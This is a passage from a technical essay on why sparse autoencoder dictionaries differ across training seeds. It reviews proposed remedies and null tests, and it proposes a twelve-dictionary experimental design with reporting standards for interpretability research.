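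Besides stability, Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs can separate the objects in collages of four. Archetypal SAEs identified the objects with 94% to 96% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for ordinary ones. This result doesn't depend on comparing runs, so the critique doesn't apply to it. The test would still be worth repeating with an ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids.

### An offset that makes vectors look alike

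Brzozowski and Chung also identified a problem with cosine similarity. It compares directions from the origin, so if all the activations share a large average, every centroid points in roughly the same direction and any two appear similar.

For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. Adding an offset of 0.75 to the third coordinate of both gives (1, 0, 0.75) and (0, 1, 0.75), whose cosine is 0.36, although the difference between the vectors is unchanged. The real centroids behaved similarly. Their average cosine was 0.362 on Pythia-160M and 0.298 on DINOv2, and subtracting the average activation reduced both to almost exactly zero.

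Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the data, which would remove the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the notebook or the accompanying software library. But the notebook is a small demonstration, so the full experiments may have handled the data differently. An offset that gives unrelated vectors a cosine of 0.3 also can't account for a score of 0.927 on its own. The issue doesn't affect the ablations, because Brzozowski and Chung centered the data for all of them.

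### Which randomness each study varied

The archetypal comparison looked fair partly because "different seeds" can refer to different things. Brzozowski and Chung compared three studies by what changed between runs. The table adds Gerasimov and colleagues and Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, who describe their own procedures:

| Study | Starting weights | Order of the data |
|---|---|---|
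| Paulo and Belrose | Different | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Different | Same |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Different | Same |
| Fel and colleagues | Same decoder, different encoder | Different |
| Choi and colleagues | Different | Different |

The entry for Song and colleagues comes from their code. It seeds the random-number generator once, before any SAE trains, and then gives each SAE its own seed for the starting weights. All the SAEs therefore receive the same training batches.

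Fel and colleagues gave their ordinary SAEs new starting weights in every run, but changed only the encoder's starting weights in their archetypal SAEs. The difference between 0.542 and 0.927 therefore confounds the effect of the hull with that of the starting point, as layout A confounded illness with the day. Only Choi and colleagues changed both the weights and the order. Their design is the closest to two laboratories working separately, although the runs all used the same data.

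### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung offer a competing remedy as well as a critique. Their paper *Aligned Training* (2026) starts from the dot product uᵢ · vᵢ of a feature's encoder direction and decoder vector. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to 1 for many features and close to 0 for many others. Features with a higher product are more likely to have a counterpart in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and are somewhat easier to explain (a correlation of 0.32).

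Aligned training forces the product to equal 1. The SAE learns an unrestricted vector aᵢ for each feature and calculates the encoder direction from it:

$$u_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i$$

If v is (1, 0) and a is (0.2, 0.5), their dot product is 0.2. The formula adds 0.8 times v to a, which gives an encoder direction of (1, 0.5), whose dot product with v is 1. If we ignore the offsets, a feature then has strength 1 when the activation equals its decoder vector.

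Aligned training adds no settings to tune and almost no computation. It improved reconstruction in most comparisons and nearly eliminated dead features. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 features, it kept TopK dictionaries from different seeds closer together throughout training than they were without it. It doesn't give the runs a common starting point, so it avoids the flaw that Brzozowski and Chung found in archetypal SAEs.

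The gain in stability is harder to interpret. Like PW-MCC, the measure includes dead features in its average, so reviving them would raise it even if the features that were already alive became no more reproducible. Most of the runs also used only 50 million tokens, so aligned training might reach the same level of agreement sooner rather than a higher one.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint removes a rotational freedom that lets seeds settle on different dictionaries. This argument can't apply to the plane example, because rotating all the encoder and decoder vectors in the plane together leaves every product uᵢ · vᵢ unchanged. Dictionaries A and B therefore satisfy the constraint equally well.

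### Weight regularization

A simpler remedy is to penalize large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small multiple of the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. Since they also fixed every decoder vector at length one, the penalty affected only the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the third layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds.

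The shared portion of the live features, by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died, leaving only 1,699 alive at k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose from under 328 (2% of 16,384) to about 595 (35% of 1,699), a much smaller increase than the one in the percentage.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but they didn't train one. That comparison is essential because several studies had already found more agreement between narrower dictionaries.

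Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Judged by decoder vectors alone, fewer than 10% of its features had a match above 0.7, and the penalty raised this to about 50%. Lim and colleagues used the same layer of Pythia-70M with half as many features and no such penalty, and found that 64% matched in both other runs at k = 64. The penalty may have fixed a problem specific to the baseline's training setup.

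The penalty also seemed to make features better for steering. Among features with a valid explanation, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But only 185 of the 300 sampled features had a valid explanation with the penalty, compared with all 300 without it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%.

### Pooling the features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues combined several independently seeded SAEs after training, rather than changing how an SAE trains. They pooled the SAEs' features, discarding any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to a feature already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared among the source SAEs. They then used the 16,384 most frequent features as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens.

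The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable features to dominate it. It did slightly better on two of four standard tests and slightly worse on the other two. The main drawback is having to train the source SAEs.

The source runs start from different weights, so a feature's recurrence across them is evidence that it is stable, at least for a fixed data order. The stability of the finished dictionary is less certain. After the brief training, some of its features had moved toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. A direct test would compare two pooled dictionaries built from separate sets of seeds, but nobody seems to have published one.

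Pooling also discards rare findings by design. Paulo and Belrose's feature for Supreme Court citations would probably be among the first removed, because it had no counterpart in the other run.

### Solving for each activation separately

Choi and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature strengths in a single step and often gets them wrong even when the dictionary is right. Suppose a dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 0). An encoder that uses the decoder vectors as its directions gives the first feature a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 0.6, although the first alone reproduces the activation. Training then adjusts both vectors to fit this faulty estimate.

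Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the strengths that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i z_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

With λ = 0.1, the example's solution is 0.9 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The penalty makes the first strength slightly too small, so a second step recalculates the strengths of the active features without the penalty and gets 1. ConSDL then updates the dictionary, adding another penalty when two features that are active together have very similar vectors.

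In tests on four models, two for images and two for text, ConSDL's matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. That is 17.6% above the average of six other kinds of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. On whether matched features fire on the same inputs, ConSDL scored 13.3% above the best alternative. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so these runs were more independent than those in most studies.

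Choi and colleagues chose ConSDL's sparsity penalty partly by how well the dictionaries agreed, which may make ConSDL look slightly more stable than it is. They chose the penalty for ReLU SAEs the same way, but fixed k in advance for the TopK methods. They left out archetypal SAEs because they couldn't get stable results from them. Gerasimov and colleagues had also left them out, after failing to get competitive reconstruction on text.

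ConSDL is slower than TopK. For 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as long per token, and using the finished dictionary took about 22 times as long, not counting the time to run the language model. The largest model tested had about 160 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method is practical for much larger ones.

A higher agreement score isn't always better, because filling a dictionary with copies of features that are easy to find makes it look more reproducible. In an experiment on the image model CLIP, removing ConSDL's penalty on similar vectors raised the average cosine between runs from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then near-duplicates of others in the same dictionary.

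### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

The case for all these remedies rests on the assumption that dictionaries which agree more are also closer to the truth. Choi and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with between 3,072 and 12,288 true features, which were equally common in some settings and very unequal in frequency in others. Across seven methods and 16 settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. ConSDL recovered the truth almost perfectly in every setting. TopK's average cosine with the true features fell from 0.98 for the smallest dictionary to 0.18 for the largest, even when all features were equally common.

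Choi and colleagues caution that agreement alone does not establish recovery. To see why, suppose that each run learns the true vector g plus two errors, one shared by all runs and one of its own. If g has length 1, the shared error has length β, each run's own error has length ε, and all of these are perpendicular, then

$$\cos(\text{run 1}, \text{run 2}) = \frac{1 + \beta^2}{1 + \beta^2 + \varepsilon^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{run}, \text{truth}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \beta^2 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

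| Shared error β | Own error ε | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.71 |

When runs share no error, their agreement with each other is the square of their agreement with the truth, so runs that agree more are also more accurate. A shared error can make runs agree almost perfectly while they remain as inaccurate as runs that agree only half as well.

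Runs in the synthetic experiments were unlikely to share errors. Each run had its own starting weights and data order, and the true features occurred independently of one another. Archetypal SAEs with a common set of centroids don't meet the first condition, because whatever remains of the centroids after training is the same in every run. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore not evidence that stable features in these SAEs are accurate.

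Language models probably don't meet the condition on the features, because many concepts tend to occur together. Even runs with different starting weights could then share the mixing error that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when k is too small.

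## What carries over from genomics, and a design for dictionary studies

ComBat can remove a batch effect only if several premises hold. The batches must measure the same underlying quantity. The analyst must know which batch each sample belongs to, or be able to infer it. The batch must not coincide with the comparison of interest. And the batch must do something simple, such as adding a constant or changing the scale, to columns that mean the same thing everywhere. Retraining an SAE meets some of these premises but not others, depending on what changes between the runs:

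| Premise | Seed | Training text | Training batches | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs measure the same quantity | Yes | Only if both texts sample one population | Yes | No |
| Researchers record what changed | Easy, but papers may omit it | Usually | Rarely | Yes |
| The change can vary independently of the comparison | Yes | Yes | Order yes, size only in part | Yes, with several seeds per layer |
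| The change is a shift or scale on matched columns | No | No | Untested | No |

Genomic lessons about recording and balancing nuisance variables carry over almost unchanged. Seeds are easier to handle than reagent lots because a researcher can write them down, reuse them and assign them to any condition. The published record could therefore have included Gemma Scope's shared seed, which it omits. Training batches are harder to control, because few papers describe the shuffle in enough detail to repeat it and batch size can't be changed without changing something else.

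Training text can violate the first premise, because web pages and conversations are different populations. A correction that made the dictionaries trained on them alike would remove a real difference, as surrogate variable analysis removed sex differences in the stem-cell data. The same applies to dictionaries trained on different layers.

### Nothing to adjust until the features match

Suppose an analyst runs the same 1,000 tokens through two dictionaries, puts the feature strengths in one table and treats each dictionary as a batch. Feature 17 responds to apostrophes in dictionary A, with an average strength of 0.20, and to legal citations in dictionary B, with an average of 0.05. ComBat would estimate a batch shift and bring the two averages together. Feature 17 would then look consistent, but its values would still track apostrophes in the rows from dictionary A and legal citations in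 the rows from dictionary B.

Matching therefore has to come before any adjustment, but it solves the problem only for features that have a counterpart. In the earlier example of a plane, dictionary A had vectors at 90, 210 and 330 degrees, and dictionary B had vectors at 30, 150 and 270. Suppose the analyst pairs A's vector at 90 degrees with B's at 30, which is one of its two nearest neighbors. On activations of length one, the two features have these strengths:

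| Direction of the activation | A's feature at 90° | B's feature at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 150° | 1 | 0 |
| 330° | 0 | 1 |

Shifting or rescaling a column keeps equal values equal. A's feature has the same strength at 30 and 150 degrees, but B's does not, so neither adjustment can convert one column into the other. The analyst could rebuild each activation from all of A's features and encode it with B. That works, but it computes B's values from the rebuilt activations rather than correcting A's values.

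Genomic corrections could still apply to studies like the one on feature drift, which used one fixed dictionary on two models, if the corrections' other assumptions hold.

### When more data would make dictionaries agree

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when more activations would bring SAEs closer to one dictionary. It compares an SAE trained on N activations with one trained on a random fraction q of them. The distance between two dictionaries is

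$$d(\theta, \theta') = \min_{P} \lVert D(\theta) - D(\theta')\,P \rVert_F$$

where θ stands for all of an SAE's weights, D(θ) is its list of decoder vectors scaled to length one, and P is any reordering of the features. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared differences, so d is zero only if the two dictionaries contain the same vectors. The theorem has four conditions:

- **A common objective.** Both runs use the same kind of SAE, preprocessing and loss, and they draw on the same population of activations with the same weighting.
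- **Statistical consistency.** As N grows, the average loss on the sample approaches the average loss R on the whole population, for every possible SAE at once.
- **Successful optimization.** Training approaches the lowest loss that the sample allows.
- **Identifiability.** All SAEs with the lowest possible R have the same features, apart from their order, and any dictionary that differs from theirs has a loss higher by a definite margin.

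If all four hold, the distance between the two dictionaries shrinks to zero as N grows. The proof is short. Let a be the largest gap between the sample loss and R, let η be the amount by which training misses the lowest sample loss, and let R* be the lowest possible R. The trained SAE then satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^* + 2a + \eta$$

By identifiability, a dictionary ε or more from the best one has a loss at least Δ(ε) above R*. A trained dictionary can therefore be that far away only if 2a + η is at least Δ(ε). More data reduces a, and better training reduces η. Once 2a + η falls below Δ(ε), both runs produce dictionaries within ε of the best one, and therefore within 2ε of each other.

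The plane example violates identifiability. Dictionaries A and B have the same loss, but each vector in A is 60 degrees from its partner in B. Paired vectors are therefore a distance of 1 apart, which makes d equal to √3, or about 1.73. The margin Δ at that distance is zero, so the argument can't rule out either dictionary. Another billion activations would give a more precise estimate of the plane, but the two dictionaries would still have equal loss.

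Near ties are also a problem. If A were slightly better than B, enough data would show it. But sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a margin one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as much data.

More data also doesn't guarantee successful optimization. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. When runs with different seeds train on identical data and still learn different dictionaries, the cause must be either incomplete optimization or a tie for the lowest loss. A clearly higher final loss in one run suggests that it got stuck, while equal losses suggest a tie, although two local optima could also happen to be equally good.

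Researchers do not know whether real activations allow only one best dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions, but it assumes a limit on how many features each data point contains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the extreme case where almost every input contains only one feature. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), even recovering the feature strengths requires conditions on the dictionary, such as low similarity between its vectors, and researchers know little about whether SAEs meet them.

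A rough calculation suggests that the classical guarantees don't cover SAEs of ordinary size. One such result, which Choi and colleagues cite, concerns a known dictionary. In its usual form, it guarantees that an activation has a unique sparsest description if the number of active features k satisfies

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors in the dictionary. With 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. Gerasimov and colleagues used 64 in a dictionary of that size. Recovery may still be possible without the guarantee, since Choi and colleagues' method managed it on synthetic data with about 60 features active at a time.

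### Does a dictionary have to be unique?

Many uses of SAEs don't require a single correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They compare finding features to dividing a space into categories, which one can do in several useful ways.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give this view a practical form by distinguishing between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. SAEs have done poorly at acting on known concepts. In one evaluation the paper describes, which used 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did not beat classifiers built directly on the model's activations. But those classifiers need someone to name the concept first. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to test, such as which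 qualities of a headline predict how many people click on it.

Seed dependence does little harm to this kind of work if researchers check each hypothesis independently. Suppose a researcher uses a dictionary to form the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks. The researcher can ask people to label new headlines as surprising or not, then test whether the surprising ones get more clicks, all without the SAE. Another seed might have led to a different hypothesis, so the researcher may have missed a good one, but a result confirmed this way doesn't depend on the seed. The sequencing consortium similarly used PCR to confirm junctions that only one program had found.

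Song and colleagues argue that the field should nevertheless make consistency a priority, because results can't accumulate if each run produces different features. Their argument is strongest for claims that a model lacks a feature, has a certain number of features, or gained a new one through fine-tuning, because a single dictionary can't establish any of these. For example, an auditor who finds no deception feature in one dictionary has not shown that the model lacks one.

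*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), an applied study that used SAEs to interpret a small model of patient records, reports its own reproducibility. Only 21% of the features reappeared across three seeds, so it warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers. Different features also drove the mortality predictions in different runs. The main findings about predicting mortality seemed stable, but the study did not measure how much they varied. Measuring that would have been more useful than the 21% figure, because readers would rely on the findings.

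### Null tests for dictionaries

A useful decomposition should do better on a trained model than on one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted TopK SAEs to the trained models and to several versions with random weights. One version kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and another randomized these too. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

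They then had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE and use the explanations to identify the tokens that activated them. Among the larger models, those with trained and random weights had similar scores, while the control scored near chance. At the smallest sizes, the random models scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' null test on GPT-2.

Random networks can produce interpretable features because text is already sparse. If the input is a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary D, with strengths z, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

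$$W(Dz) = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change but the strengths stay the same, so an SAE can recover a feature for the word "papers" from the output even if W is random. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

The features of trained and random models did differ. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, most still responded to one or a few tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar when they compared stable and unstable features. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the text of their explanations with 88% accuracy, so the content of an explanation can be informative even when its score is not.

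*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a formal hypothesis test. Its title alludes to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found activity in a dead fish. A researcher would apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and accept a finding only if it is stronger than what the method finds in those copies. When applied to probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

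Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) did about as badly.

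TopK's success shows that the true dictionary could be recovered, so the failure of the other three looks more like a problem of optimization than of identifiability. But this result depended on the features being equally common. When some features were thousands of times as common as others, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all among the most common. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction is little evidence that an SAE has found the rare features.

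Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs that could learn only in part. One baseline fixed the decoder vectors at random values that followed the overall spread of the activations. Another let each decoder vector move, but kept its cosine with its random starting value at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder directions. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK:

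| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a property such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is somewhat too strong, because it takes the best baseline separately for each measure. Across three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show equality, because three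 seeds per group are too few to establish it. But the gaps are small enough that a good score on these benchmarks is poor evidence of meaningful features.

The baseline with movable decoder vectors is also better described as half-trained than as random, because its vectors can move substantially toward true features. Suppose a vector starts at a random direction r, perpendicular to a true feature f. Training can move it to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has length one and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with f is then 0.6. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

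Agreement between seeds, which they did not measure, should separate this baseline from a well-trained SAE. If two runs start from perpendicular vectors r₁ and r₂ and both move toward f, their final vectors have a cosine of only 0.6², or 0.36, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. If the runs share a starting vector, their final vectors would have a cosine of 0.8², or 0.64, even if they moved toward perpendicular features. Korznikov and colleagues also found that, after a tenth of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, while its decoder vectors still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values. Matches between briefly trained runs from one seed may therefore be largely due to their shared starting values.

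### Twelve dictionaries

A researcher can estimate the seed, data-order and text effects in one crossed design. They choose one model and layer, and two corpora of equal size, such as web pages and conversations. They shuffle each corpus randomly in two ways and train three SAEs on each shuffle, using the same three seeds for the starting weights every time. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 SAEs, all with the same width, sparsity and number of training steps. The large SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained each took about 12 hours on one GPU, so twelve would take about six days.

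Twelve dictionaries form 66 pairs. The first shuffle of the web pages and the first shuffle of the conversations have nothing in common except their number, so two runs on different corpora always differ in data order as well. The shares of matching features below are invented:

| What differs between the two runs | Number of pairs | Matching features |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 12 | 60% |
| Order | 6 | 75% |
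| Seed and order | 12 | 52% |
| Text and order | 12 | 50% |
| Text, order and seed | 24 | 40% |

Each effect comes from comparing two rows that differ in one respect:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a data order | 60 − 52 | 8 points |
| Sharing the starting weights | 75 − 52 | 23 points |
| Changing the text | 52 − 40 | 12 points |

With these figures, a laboratory that trained one SAE on each corpus with different seeds would find that 60% of the features did not match. 48 of those 60 points appear even between runs on the same text, so the laboratory would be wrong to attribute the whole 60% to the text. Comparing the 60% with the 40% from ordinary seed experiments would also mislead, because the order of the data changed along with the text. The 8-point difference between 48% and 40% would show how much the published seed studies, most of which fixed the order,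 overstate the agreement between independent laboratories.

Each SAE appears in eleven pairs, so the pairs are not independent measurements. If pairs differ only because some runs match others better than average, the mean over all pairs of n runs has n − 1 times the variance of a mean over the same number of independent pairs. The factor is 2 for three runs and 8 for nine. Error bars should therefore reflect the number of runs. Treating the thousands of features in each dictionary as replicates would be worse still, like treating cells from one mouse as separate mice.

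The design compares only two corpora, so it can't show how much texts differ in general. The text effect also combines the difference between populations with ordinary sampling variation. Replacing the second shuffle of each corpus with a second random sample from the same source would separate these without extra runs, but would mix the effects of order and sample. A random shuffle also changes both the contents of the training batches and their order. Adding a shuffle that changes only the order of the batches would separate these two effects, but would require six more SAEs.

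Two kinds of control would make the results easier to interpret. One is to train a few SAEs with different seeds on a copy of the model with random weights. The other is modeled on the sequencing consortium's spike-ins. The researcher adds a few hundred known random vectors to the activations before training the SAEs, at known strengths and a wide range of frequencies, and checks which of them each dictionary recovers. The researcher could then estimate how rare a feature can be before a run misses it. However, random vectors may be easier or harder to find than real features, just as purified RNA differs from a patient's sample.

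### What to report

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss, but a single stability figure depends heavily on how a match is defined. In Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma with 50 million activations, 83% of features matched the reference by their looser measure but only 29% by the strict one. Jedryszek and Crook report the average best cosine, the share of features with a best cosine above 0.7, and the share that passes Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. Publishing the full distribution of cosines would let readers apply any threshold.

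Studies should report the number of live features alongside these figures, and the rule used to count them. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as alive if the cosine between its encoder direction and decoder vector exceeds 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million. The same dictionary could have quite different shares of live features under the two rules.

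Researchers should also check whether matched features fire on the same inputs, because features with similar vectors can still differ in strength. In one of Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, a ReLU SAE's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones, but its feature strengths correlated with the true strengths at only 0.83. Recalculating the strengths for each input, with the dictionary unchanged, raised the correlation to 0.98.

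A study's conclusion is the most useful thing to replicate. Laboratories in the microarray and sequencing projects agreed better on differences between samples than on the readings, and dictionaries may behave similarly. A researcher who claims that a model represents refusal differently after fine-tuning can repeat the whole analysis with each of the twelve dictionaries, including the search for the relevant features. If the conclusion holds in all of them, differences between their features matter less. The paper should also list the seeds, shuffles and software versions, so that others don't have to reconstruct them as the critics of Mouse ENCODE did.

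### How many runs a single feature needs

Three seeds are enough for a rough estimate of the average overlap, but not for a strong claim about one feature. If a feature's reappearance probability is p, the chance of finding it in all n other independent runs is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that is still compatible with such a result, at one-sided 95% confidence, satisfies

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

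The same reasoning gives an upper bound for a feature that appears in none of the other runs:

| Other runs | Found in all of them: p is at least | Found in none of them: p is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In a three-seed study, a feature that appears in all three runs might therefore return in less than a quarter of new runs, while one that appears in only one run might return in more than three quarters. Five other runs can be enough to show that a feature returns more than half the time, but it takes 29 to show that it returns at least 90% of the time.

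The calculation requires independent runs. In the twelve-dictionary design, each SAE has four others with the same text and a different seed, but these four use only two sets of starting weights, so the cautious value of n is 2. Gerasimov and colleagues' 95 comparisons support a bound of 0.97 only for the one text and data order they used, and the bound for another laboratory could be lower.

The bounds also assume that the researcher chose the feature before looking at the other runs. Among 1,000 features that each have a reappearance probability of 0.22, about 50 will reappear in both of two other runs by chance. Someone who searches a whole dictionary for features that replicate will pick up many of these, much as a genomic study of 20,000 genes picks up false positives. Researchers can avoid this by selecting features with one set of seeds and estimating their reappearance probabilities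 with another.
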